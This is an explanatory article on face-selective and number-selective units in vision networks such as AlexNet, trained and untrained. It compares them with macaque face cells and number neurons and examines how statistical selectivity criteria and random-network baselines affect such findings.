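# Face-Selective and Number-Selective Units in Vision Networks Not Trained for Them

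## Network units and the neurons they are compared with

Face-selective units and number-selective units are small parts of image-processing neural networks. A face-selective unit responds more strongly to pictures of faces than to pictures of other things. A number-selective unit responds most strongly when a picture shows a particular number of items, such as four dots, largely regardless of how the items look. Researchers have reported both kinds of unit in networks that nobody trained to find faces or to count. Some of these networks had been trained only to name the objects in photographs. Others had not been trained at all, so their internal settings were still at their random starting values.

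For decades, neuroscientists have known of neurons that behave similarly, mostly from recordings in monkeys. The resemblance may mean that brains and artificial networks arrive at the same categories because those categories are useful or easy to extract from images. It may also come from how researchers decide which units to call selective.

### From pixels to units

Much of this work uses convolutional neural networks, which process an image through a series of layers. A standard example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built to recognise objects in photographs (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). Better networks have long since replaced it in practice, but researchers still often use it as a model of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition.

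AlexNet takes a 224 × 224 pixel colour image as input. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 numbers called weights. The computer lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a high total where a bright region lies to the left of a dark one. The computer then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of totals is a channel, and a layer has one channel for each filter.

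Next comes rectification: every negative total becomes zero, and positive totals stay as they are. The response *r* at one position is therefore

*r* = max(0, Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + *b*)

where the *xᵢ* are the inputs under the filter, the *wᵢ* are its weights and *b* is the bias. Without a step of this kind extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

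After some layers AlexNet also applies pooling, which replaces each 3 × 3 block of neighbouring responses in a channel with the largest of them. The blocks overlap because each starts two positions from the last. Pooling roughly halves the width and height of the grid and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of an object. *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) compares convolution with simple cells in early visual cortex, which filter a small region of the image, and pooling with complex cells there, which combine responses across a patch.

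From the second layer on, the filters work on the channels of the layer below instead of on pixels. A filter can then respond to a combination of edges, and a filter further up to a combination of those combinations. The region of the image that affects a single response also grows. Calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths, it measures 163 × 163 pixels by the fifth layer, slightly more than half the area of the image. A response at that depth could in principle depend on a whole face or on a scatter of dots.

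AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 filters, each applied at 13 × 13 = 169 positions, which gives 43,264 responses. Each response belongs to a unit, defined as one channel at one position. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) count units this way in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. The 169 units of a channel share all their weights, but they can respond quite differently to the same picture because each covers a different part of it. One may cover an entire face while another, at the edge of the grid, covers an ear and some background. The layer has only 256 independent sets of weights, so a count of 200 selective units does not show whether they come from 200 filters or from two.

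AlexNet has three fully connected layers above its convolutional layers, and every unit in them takes input from all units of the layer below. The last has 1,000 units, one for each object category. Baek and colleagues discarded the classifying layers of their network and examined the final convolutional layer, as did Nasr and colleagues with theirs.

### Random weights and training

Krizhevsky and colleagues drew their starting weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Another common method sets the standard deviation according to the number of inputs each unit receives. The variance of a sum of *n* independent terms grows in proportion to *n*, so weights with a standard deviation of 1/√*n* keep signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. A fifth-layer filter in the original AlexNet has 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 inputs, so the rule gives a standard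 deviation of about 0.024. Baek and colleagues used a standard method that controls signal strength in this way.

An untrained network still has its initial random weights, but its architecture already suits images. Its designers chose small filters, applied the same filter everywhere, and added rectification and pooling. These choices fit images because nearby pixels tend to be related and the same pattern can appear anywhere. Once the weights are set, a given picture always produces the same responses, and almost any unit will respond more to some pictures than to others.

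Training changes a network's weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection labelled by hand. They fed the photographs through the network in batches of 128. For each batch, the computer compared the network's output with the correct labels, calculated whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusted all 60 million weights and biases accordingly. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the photographs.

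An ImageNet label names only the most prominent object in a photograph. A picture labelled with a breed of dog may also show the owner's face, and a picture of oranges may show one orange or seven. A network can therefore be trained on many images of faces and groups of objects without ever receiving a label for "face" or "seven".

### Face cells

Researchers compare face-selective units with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of the ventral stream. Removing this area leaves a monkey's visual acuity intact but severely impairs its ability to learn to tell things apart by sight. In 1969, Charles Gross and his colleagues reported a neuron there that appeared selective for the shape of a monkey's hand. In 1972, they reported a few neurons that responded best to photographs of faces among the stimuli they tried.

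*Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque* (Desimone, Albright and colleagues, 1984) reports the first systematic survey. The team recorded from 151 neurons in three anaesthetised animals and tested each neuron with bars, edges and a set of 14 objects, including a model head, a hand, an apple, a snake and several brushes. Of the 110 neurons that responded well enough to study, 44 responded similarly to everything. Most of the neurons that the team could classify depended on shape, colour or texture. Another 28 responded to some objects but not others, and the team could not explain why; one of these neurons might respond to a brush and a hand, for example. Only three neurons responded best to faces, and two to hands.

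Face cells were much more common in one small zone deep in the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. In that zone, 17 of 50 neurons responded strongly to the model face and weakly or not at all to the other stimuli in the initial set. Desimone and colleagues then tested all 20 face cells with altered faces. The cells responded to every intact face, human or monkey, at different sizes and across a wide part of the visual field. Removing the eyes or the snout weakened the response, in one well-studied cell by about 40%. Rearranging the pieces of the face almost eliminated it, although many of the original lines and edges remained. This is good evidence that the cells were not simply responding to one edge or patch of colour. General excitement is also an unlikely explanation, because the model snake and spider, which alarmed monkeys in their home cages, did not activate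 the cells.

The survey also showed that, in all such work, a neuron can be called selective only relative to the stimuli it was shown. Desimone and colleagues pointed out that some of their neurons would have seemed unresponsive if the set had not included the one object they responded to.

Brain imaging later showed researchers where to record. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) describes six face patches in each hemisphere of the macaque brain, each with a high concentration of cells that respond more to faces than to other objects. *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding* (2018) repeats the usual description of a face cell, which responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects and keeps this preference when the image changes in size or position. It is less clear how much these cells depend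 on the whole face. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022), researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between photographs of macaques. Neurons in two of the anterior patches responded mainly to single features and hardly at all to particular combinations. The experiment tested responses to differences between faces, so it does not overturn the earlier result on scrambled faces, but it makes "responds to the whole face" a doubtful standard for judging a network unit.

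### Number neurons and Weber's law

Numerosity is the number of items in a scene, taken as a visual property rather than a symbol such as "4". It is hard to isolate because simple image properties, called low-level cues, tend to change with it. Five dots cover more area and have more total edge than two dots of the same size, and in the same space they usually lie closer together. A neuron that responds to one of these cues can therefore look as if it responds to number.

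Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002), in *Representation of the Quantity of Visual Items in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, trained two monkeys to look at a display of one to five dots, wait one second, and release a lever if the next display had the same number. The size and position of the dots varied throughout. In further displays, the researchers equalised total area, total circumference or density across numbers, arranged the dots in lines or regular shapes, or replaced them with other figures. The monkeys could do the task with these displays without extra training.

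While the first display was on the screen, the activity of 131 of 352 prefrontal neurons (37%) varied with the number of items. A typical neuron among these fires most at one number, its preferred numerosity, and progressively less as the number moves away in either direction. The neuron's tuning curve plots its average response against number. The type of display also had a significant effect on only 22 of the 131 neurons. When the monkeys made mistakes, the neurons' response to their preferred numerosity fell to about 85% of its level on correct trials, so the activity was at least correlated with the judgement.

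Because only five numbers were tested, the shape of the curves is in some doubt. Of the 131 neurons, 54 had a preferred numerosity of one and 27 a preferred numerosity of five, but a neuron that simply fired less, or more, with every added item would also reach its maximum at one end of the range. Nieder and Merten, in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities* (2007), therefore extended the work on peaked tuning to larger numbers. Roitman, Brannon and Platt, in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (2007), did find parietal neurons whose responses rose or fell steadily with totals from 2 to 32, and suggested that these neurons may supply the input to neurons with a preferred numerosity. Their network counterpart is a summation unit, whose response only rises or only falls as the number of items grows.

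The parietal cortex also contains neurons with peaked tuning, though how common they are varies by region. Nieder, Freedman and Miller found that only 16 of 222 neurons in parietal area 7a were selective for number. The recordings in *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"* (2013) came from the ventral intraparietal area, another parietal region, where neurons signalled number earlier than those in the prefrontal cortex. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) describes similar neurons in the human medial temporal lobe and in the brains of crows.

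Researchers usually describe the tuning of these neurons with the help of Weber's law, a nineteenth-century rule about perception. It holds that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus, Δ*I*, is a constant fraction of the stimulus *I*:

Δ*I* / *I* = constant

An observer who needs one extra item to notice a change from three needs about ten to notice a change from thirty. Gustav Fechner extended the rule by proposing that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal distances, so 2 and 4 are as far apart as 4 and 8.

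Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, tested whether the prefrontal neurons fit this picture. On an ordinary number axis the tuning curves are lopsided, with a steep fall towards smaller numbers and a gentler one towards larger numbers, and they are wider for neurons with a larger preferred numerosity. On a logarithmic axis they become roughly symmetric and about equally wide. With the peak set to 1, the response to *n* items is then approximately

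*r*(*n*) = exp[−(log *n* − log *p*)² / 2σ²]

where *p* is the preferred numerosity and the width σ is the same for all neurons. The average fit of a symmetric bell curve to the responses during the first display, on a measure with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.72 on the ordinary axis to 0.89 on the logarithmic one.

A cube-root axis did almost as well, at 0.86, so the data support a compressed scale more firmly than a logarithmic one in particular. Behaviour alone does not show whether the scale is compressed. Monkeys confuse neighbouring numbers more than distant ones, and they find it harder to tell 4 from 5 than 1 from 2. A compressed scale predicts both effects, but so does a model with symmetric curves on an ordinary axis, each wider in proportion to its preferred numerosity. The second model does not predict the lopsided curves seen on an ordinary axis.

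### Three meanings of "spontaneous"

Papers on selective units often describe them as arising "spontaneously" or "innately", and the words cover three different situations.

In the weakest sense of "spontaneously", the network has had no labels for the category, though its training photographs may well contain faces or groups of things. Nasr and colleagues use the word this way for a network "merely trained on visual object recognition". Neuroscientists mean much the same thing when they apply it to number neurons in monkeys without number training, since an adult monkey has seen groups of objects all its life.

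In a stricter sense, "not trained for" a category means that the network's training pictures contain no examples of it. Researchers can try to remove every face from the pictures, and the animal counterpart is to raise monkeys that never see a face. The idea hardly makes sense for numerosity, because any photograph of objects shows some number of them.

The strictest sense is *no training*, where the network is untrained as defined above. Baek and colleagues write of the "complete absence of training" and relate their work to a long dispute about whether face cells are innate. Infant primates' preference for looking at face-like objects and reports of face-selective neurons in infant animals support innateness, while evidence that monkeys take about a year to develop robust tuning to faces counts against it. Units in a network trained on photographs have little bearing on this dispute because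 the photographs may have shaped them. Experience can't explain a unit's selectivity in an untrained network, so the possible explanations are the network's design, the draw of the weights and the choice of test pictures.

### Convergence or artefact

One interpretation of the findings is that networks and brains converge independently on the same features because the structure of images, the demands of recognising objects or the layered design of visual systems favours them. Another is that the selectivity is an artefact of the selectivity criterion, the statistical rule a study uses to decide which units count as selective. A rule that wrongly admitted only one unit in a thousand would still admit about 43 of the 43,264 units in one AlexNet layer. Differences in low-level cues between the picture sets could cause many more units to pass, and do so reliably.

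The readings predict different results with new pictures. A unit that responds to faces as such should still do so when researchers use other photographs and match them more closely for contrast, outline and texture. If a unit was classed as face-selective only because of the original pictures, it should lose much of its selectivity. Similarly, if convergence is the right reading, a unit's preference for four items should survive new controls for area and density and a wider range of numbers. A preference that is an artefact could shift or disappear when the test changes.

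Researchers can also test other categories. If units count as selective mainly because of the criterion used to pick them, researchers should find "selective" units about as easily for chairs, or for an arbitrary collection of pictures, as for faces. If networks converge on faces in particular, faces should differ from other categories, for example by yielding more selective units, stronger responses or better agreement between separately built networks. The units should also contribute to what the network can do, so silencing them should harm face detection or number comparison more than silencing the same number of other units.

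A resemblance between network units and neurons is weak evidence if both were selected for it. If a study selects units because they respond more to faces, their average response to faces is bound to be high, and the neurons went through a similar selection. Resemblances that the criterion did not require, such as tolerance of changes in size or tuning curves that become symmetric on a logarithmic axis, are more informative. Even these count for less if a simple mechanism unrelated to number can produce them.

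Many units may not fit either reading neatly. For example, a unit might respond reliably, on any set of photographs, to a round shape with two dark spots in its upper half. This response could help a network find faces, but the unit would not distinguish a face from a bowling ball.

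## How a unit is judged selective

The rules for calling a unit selective come largely from work on neurons, where a researcher may have a few hundred cells and limited time to test each. Nasr and colleagues matched their number of test images to the number used in monkey experiments. A network layer has tens of thousands of units, and researchers can show it as many images as they like, so the same rules can give quite different results.

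Networks are also deterministic, so a unit responds the same way each time it is shown the same picture, whereas a neuron's firing varies. The noise in a test on network units therefore comes from differences between images, such as the width of a face or the spacing of eight dots. A low *p*-value means that a difference would probably reappear with new images made or chosen in the same way. It does not show how large the difference is or which property of the images causes it.

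### The test for faces

Baek and colleagues selected units using 200 greyscale images from each of six categories: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They matched the categories for luminance, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to each of the other five categories, with *p* < 0.001 in a two-sided rank-sum test for each comparison. They did not correct for the number of units tested.

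A rank-sum test on faces and chairs puts all 400 responses in order, from weakest to strongest, and checks whether the faces sit higher in the order than chance would place them. The result amounts to the proportion of face–chair pairs in which the face gets the stronger response. A unit with no preference scores about 0.5. With *n* images in each category, chance moves this proportion around with a standard deviation of

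√[(2*n* + 1) / 12*n*²]

and *p* < 0.001 requires a distance of about 3.29 standard deviations from 0.5. For 200 images per category, that works out at a proportion of only 0.60. With 20 images per category a unit would need 0.80, and with 2,000 it would need 0.53. "Face-selective at *p* < 0.001" therefore does not describe any fixed degree of preference.

The face-selectivity index (FSI) is meant to measure the degree. Baek and colleagues took their formula from earlier recordings in monkeys:

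FSI = (*R̄*<sub>face</sub> − *R̄*<sub>nonface</sub>) / √[(σ²<sub>face</sub> + σ²<sub>nonface</sub>) / 2]

Here *R̄* is a unit's average response to a group of images and σ² is the variance of its responses within that group. An FSI of 1 means that the two averages lie one typical standard deviation apart. An older index, also common in work on monkeys, is a contrast ratio:

(*R̄*<sub>face</sub> − *R̄*<sub>nonface</sub>) / (*R̄*<sub>face</sub> + *R̄*<sub>nonface</sub>)

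The face-selectivity index equals 1/3 when a unit responds twice as strongly to faces as to other things, and 1 when it responds only to faces.

The two indices can rank units in opposite orders. Suppose a unit's average response is 11 for faces and 10 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. Its FSI is 2, because the two sets of responses hardly overlap, but its contrast ratio is below 0.05. If another unit responds to only one image, one of the 200 faces, its contrast ratio is 1, the highest possible value, but its FSI is 0.1. Rectification makes units like the second one common. The contrast ratio is also unreliable if responses can be negative, because the two averages may then sum to zero.

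Both indices lump all the non-face images together, so a unit could score well on either while responding more strongly to flowers than to faces. The rank-sum test therefore compares faces with each non-face category separately.

### The test for number

Nasr and colleagues tested 16 numerosities: 1 and every even number from 2 to 30. They drew each numerosity in three stimulus sets. In the standard set, all dots had about the same radius. One control set kept the total area of the dots and their average spacing constant. The other control set used mixed shapes and, for numerosities above four, kept the outline around the whole group constant. Each combination of numerosity and set had seven images, for a total of 16 × 3 × 7 = 336.

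They then ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) on each unit. This method treats the response to image *k*, with numerosity *i* and stimulus set *j*, as a sum of parts:

*y<sub>ijk</sub>* = μ + α*<sub>i</sub>* + β*<sub>j</sub>* + (αβ)*<sub>ij</sub>* + ε*<sub>ijk</sub>*

The term μ is the unit's overall average response, α*<sub>i</sub>* is the effect of numerosity and β*<sub>j</sub>* is the effect of the stimulus set. The interaction (αβ)*<sub>ij</sub>* lets the tuning curve's shape differ between sets, and ε*<sub>ijk</sub>* is the variation between images of the same kind. For each effect, the ANOVA divides the variation between averages by the variation between images of the same kind and converts the ratio into a *p*-value.

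A unit counted as number-selective if it showed a significant effect of numerosity (*p* < 0.01) but no significant effect of stimulus set and no significant interaction between the two. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, took "no significant effect" to mean *p* > 0.01. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* uses the same criterion, with five numerosities instead of 16. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*.

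The ANOVA treats numerosities as unordered labels, so a unit that responded strongly to 4 dots and to 22 dots, and weakly to every other number, could pass. Every unit that passes has a preferred numerosity, whatever the shape of its tuning curve. When researchers average the tuning curves of all units that prefer eight, the average must therefore peak at eight, even if the units were responding at random. A smooth decline on both sides of the peak is evidence of tuning, because the selection does not guarantee it.

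Summation units, whose responses only rise or only fall as items are added, can also pass the test for number selectivity. Nasr and colleagues classed a number-selective unit as a summation unit if its preferred numerosity was 1 or 30 and a straight line accounted for more than half of the variation in its tuning curve. This definition misses steep curves. A unit whose response drops by 40% with every added item would count as tuned to one, because a straight line accounts for only about 40% of its variation over the 16 numerosities.

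### How many units would pass by chance

The published thresholds are enough to estimate roughly how many units would pass if responses were unrelated to the category. These estimates are not results from the studies.

For a unit with no real preference, a two-sided test at 0.001 has a one in 2,000 chance of falsely showing a stronger response to faces than to chairs. That would be about 22 of the 43,264 units in AlexNet's fifth layer. This is an upper limit, because a face-selective unit must respond more strongly to faces than to all five non-face categories, not just chairs. The expected number that would do so by chance is well below one. False positives therefore can't account for the few hundred face-selective units that Baek and colleagues found in each untrained network.

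The number test is looser. A unit whose response depends on neither numerosity nor stimulus set has a 1% chance of showing a false numerosity effect and a 99% chance of meeting each of the other two conditions. The product is 0.98%, or about 370 of the 37,632 units in the final layer that Nasr and colleagues examined. Using more images does not lower this rate, because the threshold sets it.

One reviewer of Zhang and Wu's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS complained that nobody had corrected for the number of tests, and estimated that 1% of the units identified as selective were likely to be false positives. But the 1% applies to all the units tested, not just those identified as selective. In Nasr and colleagues' study, that would mean about 370 false positives, or about a tenth of the 3,601 units identified. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold would make the numerosity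 condition harder to pass, but applying the same threshold to the other two conditions would make them easier to pass, because a unit passes those by *not* reaching significance.

These chance rates are all correct only if an unselective unit responds equally, on average, to every category, and hardly any filter does. Faces tend to be rounded and chairs to have straight legs, so a filter's average responses to the two would be exactly equal only by coincidence. Matching luminance and contrast shrinks the difference without removing it. With enough images, almost any difference becomes significant, so rejecting the hypothesis of "no difference between categories" is weak evidence that a unit is selective.

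The expected number of face-selective units depends heavily on the starting assumption. Suppose instead that every unit happens to respond most strongly to one of the six categories, and that no category has an advantage. About one unit in six would respond most strongly to faces, and with unlimited images nearly all of these would pass the test, giving about 7,200 face-selective units in the layer. The raw count therefore means little until researchers compare it with the counts for hands, horns and chairs.

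### Non-significance is not invariance

To pass the number test, a unit must show no significant effect of the stimulus set. Researchers then describe it as indifferent to area, density and shape, but with only seven images per combination, the test could well miss a real effect.

Statisticians often measure the size of an effect in an ANOVA by Cohen's *f*, the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of responses within a group. By convention 0.1 is a small effect. It corresponds to about 1% of the variance left after setting aside the other effects. How easily the test detects it depends on the noncentrality parameter λ, which is the total number of images multiplied by *f*². With 16 numerosities, three sets and *n* images per combination,

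λ = 48 × *n* × *f*²

The table shows how often an ANOVA with a threshold of 0.01 would detect an effect of *f* = 0.1, calculated with the standard formulas.

| Images per combination | Total images | λ | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 3.4 | about 16% |
| 20 | 960 | 9.6 | about 59% |
| 50 | 2,400 | 24 | about 98% |
| 100 | 4,800 | 48 | over 99.9% |

A unit that depends slightly on the stimulus set passes this condition about five times out of six with seven images but almost never with 100, even though the unit and the threshold are the same.

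The interaction is even harder to detect because the effect is spread over many more combinations. With seven images per combination, the test would detect an interaction of *f* = 0.1 only about 3% of the time, and would miss even a medium-sized one (*f* = 0.25) more than half the time. This gap is more worrying because the interaction is the part of the ANOVA that would reveal a unit that follows total area instead of number. Such a unit should have differently shaped tuning curves in the set where area grows with number and in the set where area is constant.

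Zhang and Wu found that the share of number-selective units fell to zero as they added test images, and they took this as a sign that the original units were products of a small sample. But by the same arithmetic, if the units had been pure false positives, their share would have levelled off at about 1%. The fall to zero suggests instead that practically every unit depends at least a little on dot size, spacing or shape, and that large samples expose this. The criterion is too lenient with few images and far too strict with many, when it would reject even a unit that followed number almost perfectly. The neurons in monkey experiments that seemed unaffected by the type of display passed a similar test, in which real firing added noise.

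### Measures that disagree about the same unit

Researchers have tried many other measures of selectivity. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several of them to the same units of a trained AlexNet. They recorded responses to 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, in 233 of the fifth layer's 256 channels and in several thousand units of the first two fully connected layers. They compared these measures, among others:

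- **Precision:** the share of the 60 images with the strongest responses that belong to one category. Earlier researchers had called a unit an "object detector" if this exceeded 0.75.
- **Class-conditional mean activity selectivity:** the contrast ratio given above, applied to the category with the highest average response.
- **Recall at perfect precision:** the share of a category's images that produce a stronger response than every image from outside the category.
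- **Maximum informedness:** the highest value of recall + specificity − 1 at any threshold. Recall is the share of the category's images above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images below it.

The measures give very different results for the same network. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a contrast ratio above 0.9, but the highest recall at perfect precision for any unit in the sample was 0.08. That unit had a precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies, yet 92% of the butterfly photographs activated it less strongly than at least one picture of something else.

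Another unit shows where the disagreement comes from. It had a precision of 0.98 and a contrast ratio of 0.92, again for Monarch butterflies, so by the usual standard it was a butterfly detector. Of its 60 strongest images, 59 were butterflies, but those were less than 5% of the 1,241 butterfly photographs in the collection. Another 72 produced no response. Precision is calculated from only the strongest images, so it leaves out the butterflies that produced weaker responses or none. The contrast ratio is high because the unit did not respond to most photographs of other things, which lowers their average.

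The unit's maximum informedness of 0.82 also sounds good, but over 99% of the images above the threshold that produced this value were not butterflies. Gale and colleagues concluded that neither this unit nor any other they examined should be called an object detector. The 99% partly reflects how rare the category was, since only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch. A hypothetical unit with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92 would also have an informedness of 0.82. With a category that rare, about 98% of the images above its threshold would be false alarms. With six equally common categories, as in the face experiments, the figure would be about 31%.

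Measures based on generated images also give conflicting results. Gale and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures that strongly activated each unit, and asked people what they saw. For one channel in the fifth layer, people saw dogs, and the photograph that produced the strongest response was of a retriever, but the category with the highest average response was computer monitors.

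By these standards, the rank-sum test for faces is easy to pass. With 200 images per category, a unit that barely passes would have a maximum informedness of about 0.13, if its responses followed bell curves of equal width. Such a unit tends to respond slightly more to faces, but it could not detect a face on its own. Many such units together may still carry useful information.

### Stricter tests

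The simplest improvement is to report how strong each effect is. The NeurIPS reviewer who raised the missing correction also asked Zhang and Wu, "How number selective are these units?" and requested eta squared, the share of a unit's variance that numerosity explains. If a study reported that numerosity explained 60% of a unit's variance and stimulus set explained 1%, those figures would stay roughly the same with 7 images or 100, while the count of significant units would change.

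To show that the stimulus set doesn't meaningfully affect a unit's response, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first decide how large an effect to ignore, say *f* = 0.1, and then accept a unit only if the data rule out anything larger. More images make a unit with a smaller effect than this more likely to be accepted, whereas in a standard significance test they make it more likely to be rejected. At the usual 5% level, only about one in five units with no effect at all would pass the equivalence test with seven images per combination, but nearly all would pass with 100.

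Testing on held-out images guards against a different error. Units selected for their strong responses to one set of faces will seem more selective on that set than they are, because some were selected by chance. Baek and colleagues prepared 260 images per category, used 200 to select units, and kept the other 60 for training and testing a decoder. They also checked the selected units on faces from other collections. Held-out images remove the effect of chance, but new images from the same source share the cues of the old ones. If all the faces are ovals and none of the other objects are, the held-out faces will be ovals too.

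Running the same test on control categories instead of faces addresses that problem more directly. Baek and colleagues did something close to this with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and found selective units for 39 of them. A fair comparison needs the same number of images and the same comparison categories each time, since the test is much harder to pass when a category is compared with 999 others than with five.

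### Random networks as a control

An untrained network can serve as a control. If a method finds as much in a network with random weights as in a trained one, its results don't show that training produced what it found. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what goes on inside AI models, have recently run into this problem with a range of methods.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis did not correct for the number of tests, and it found "active" regions in the fish's brain. The 2025 paper describes a similar experiment on a language model with random weights. Several of the model's internal responses to 300 film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, and a decoder could predict the sentiment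 from them better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests can deal with the weak correlations, but it does not help when an effect is large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network. The paper recommends also running the whole analysis on random networks and checking whether the trained network's result stands out. Twenty random networks are enough for a *p*-value just below 0.05.

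The clearest examples come from sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite a model's internal responses as combinations of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models of up to about 7 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe each feature and measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Trained and random networks scored similarly in many settings, especially with the larger models.

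Features in the random networks tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. The standard score did not show this difference. Heap and colleagues found it only by measuring how widely each feature's activity spread over different words.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let them change only slightly, and trained the rest on ordinary language models. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted editing. If nearly random features do about as well as learned ones, a high score is poor evidence that the learned features are features of the model itself.

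Not every method fails in this way. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for 175 known features in each of three language models with random weights, which found none in two of them and 11 in the third. In vision, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares trained networks with untrained ones, raw pixels and random noise. Untrained networks predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques with an average correlation of 0.16, against 0.36 for trained networks. Without the untrained baseline, all of the 0.36 would have been attributed to training.

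Shuffling is easier to run but usually a weaker control. Baek and colleagues compared the FSI of their face-selective units with the FSI after shuffling the responses. Shuffling erases every difference between the categories, including those caused by outline or texture, so any consistent difference can lift a unit's FSI above the shuffled value. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physics equations, describes the same weakness. Every concept tested passed a shuffling test easily because the concepts varied smoothly over space and random shuffles do not. The study instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as the baseline.

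A trained network can have fewer number-selective units than an untrained one, but more sharply tuned ones. Cho and colleagues found that 7.7% of units in an untrained AlexNet passed the number test, against 5.7% in one trained on photographs, but their index of how sharply the passing units were tuned was 0.57 in the untrained network and 0.95 in the trained one. The untrained network is a useful baseline for measuring what training adds. If the claim is that an untrained network already has units for faces or number, that network is the one being tested, and the claim needs a different comparison, such as raw pixels, other categories or pictures that share the low-level cues but not the faces.

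## Face units in networks trained without face labels

A network can develop face-selective units without being given the label "face", or any labels at all. It is less clear whether the network needs pictures of faces, because most of these networks learned from photographs that included many people, and only a few experiments have tried to remove the faces.

### A face detector from unlabelled video

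In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on 10 million colour frames of 200 × 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. To estimate how common faces were, they ran a standard face detector on 100,000 small random patches from the frames. It found a face in fewer than 3% of the patches. The share of whole frames with a face was probably higher, because each frame contains many patches.

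The network was an autoencoder, which learns to rebuild its input from its own internal responses. It had three stages, each consisting of filters, a pooling step and a step that rescales every response relative to its neighbours. Unlike AlexNet, it had separate weights at every position, a billion in all, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. For each stage, training reduced the sum, over all images, of

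‖*W*₂*W*₁ᵀ*x* − *x*‖² + λ Σ*ⱼ* √(ε + *Hⱼ*(*W*₁ᵀ*x*)²)

Here *x* is the input to the stage, *W*₁ turns it into filter responses, *W*₂ turns those back into an estimate of the input, and *Hⱼ* pools the squared responses of a group of neighbouring filters. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ = 0.1, penalises having many groups active at once, so training favours filters that describe an image with few active groups, and neither term involves categories.

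Le and colleagues then looked for the unit that best separated 13,026 faces from 23,974 other pictures. For each unit, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest response, classed a picture as a face if the unit's response to it was above the threshold, and recorded the best accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Calling every picture a non-face | 64.8% |
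| Best unit in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer after training | 71.0% |
| Best of 100,000 training pictures used as a template | 74.0% |
| Best unit after training without the rescaling step | 78.5% |
| Best unit in the full trained network | 81.7% |

Two ordinary deep autoencoders and a clustering method reached between 70.9% and 72.5% accuracy. The best unit misclassified about 6,800 of the 37,000 pictures.

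The researchers chose the unit and its threshold on the same pictures that they used to report its accuracy, which normally inflates a result. But the same search through the random network reached only 67.0%, so searching added little. The template's accuracy is a stronger reason for doubt. The template measures only how similar a test picture is to one fixed picture, yet it achieves more than half of the best unit's improvement over guessing. All the test faces came from one collection and all the other pictures from ImageNet, so a crude difference in layout could separate many of them. However, the best unit kept responding to ten test faces when the team enlarged, shifted or turned them, and a fixed template would tolerate those changes poorly.

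The network also had units selective for things other than human faces. Its best unit for human bodies reached 76.7% accuracy and its best for cat faces 74.8%, with the same proportion of positive pictures in each test. Le and colleagues also retrained the network after discarding every frame in which the detector found a face. The best unit's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, slightly below the template's. Most of the improvement from training this network therefore depended on having faces in the data.

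### Detectors inside networks trained with labels

Networks that learn to name objects develop similar detectors. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built a program that displays every channel of a network while a webcam feeds it live images. In their network, which was nearly identical to AlexNet, channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer responded wherever a face appeared on camera, despite changes in size, pose and lighting. The nine training patches that activated it most were all human faces, but it also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions.

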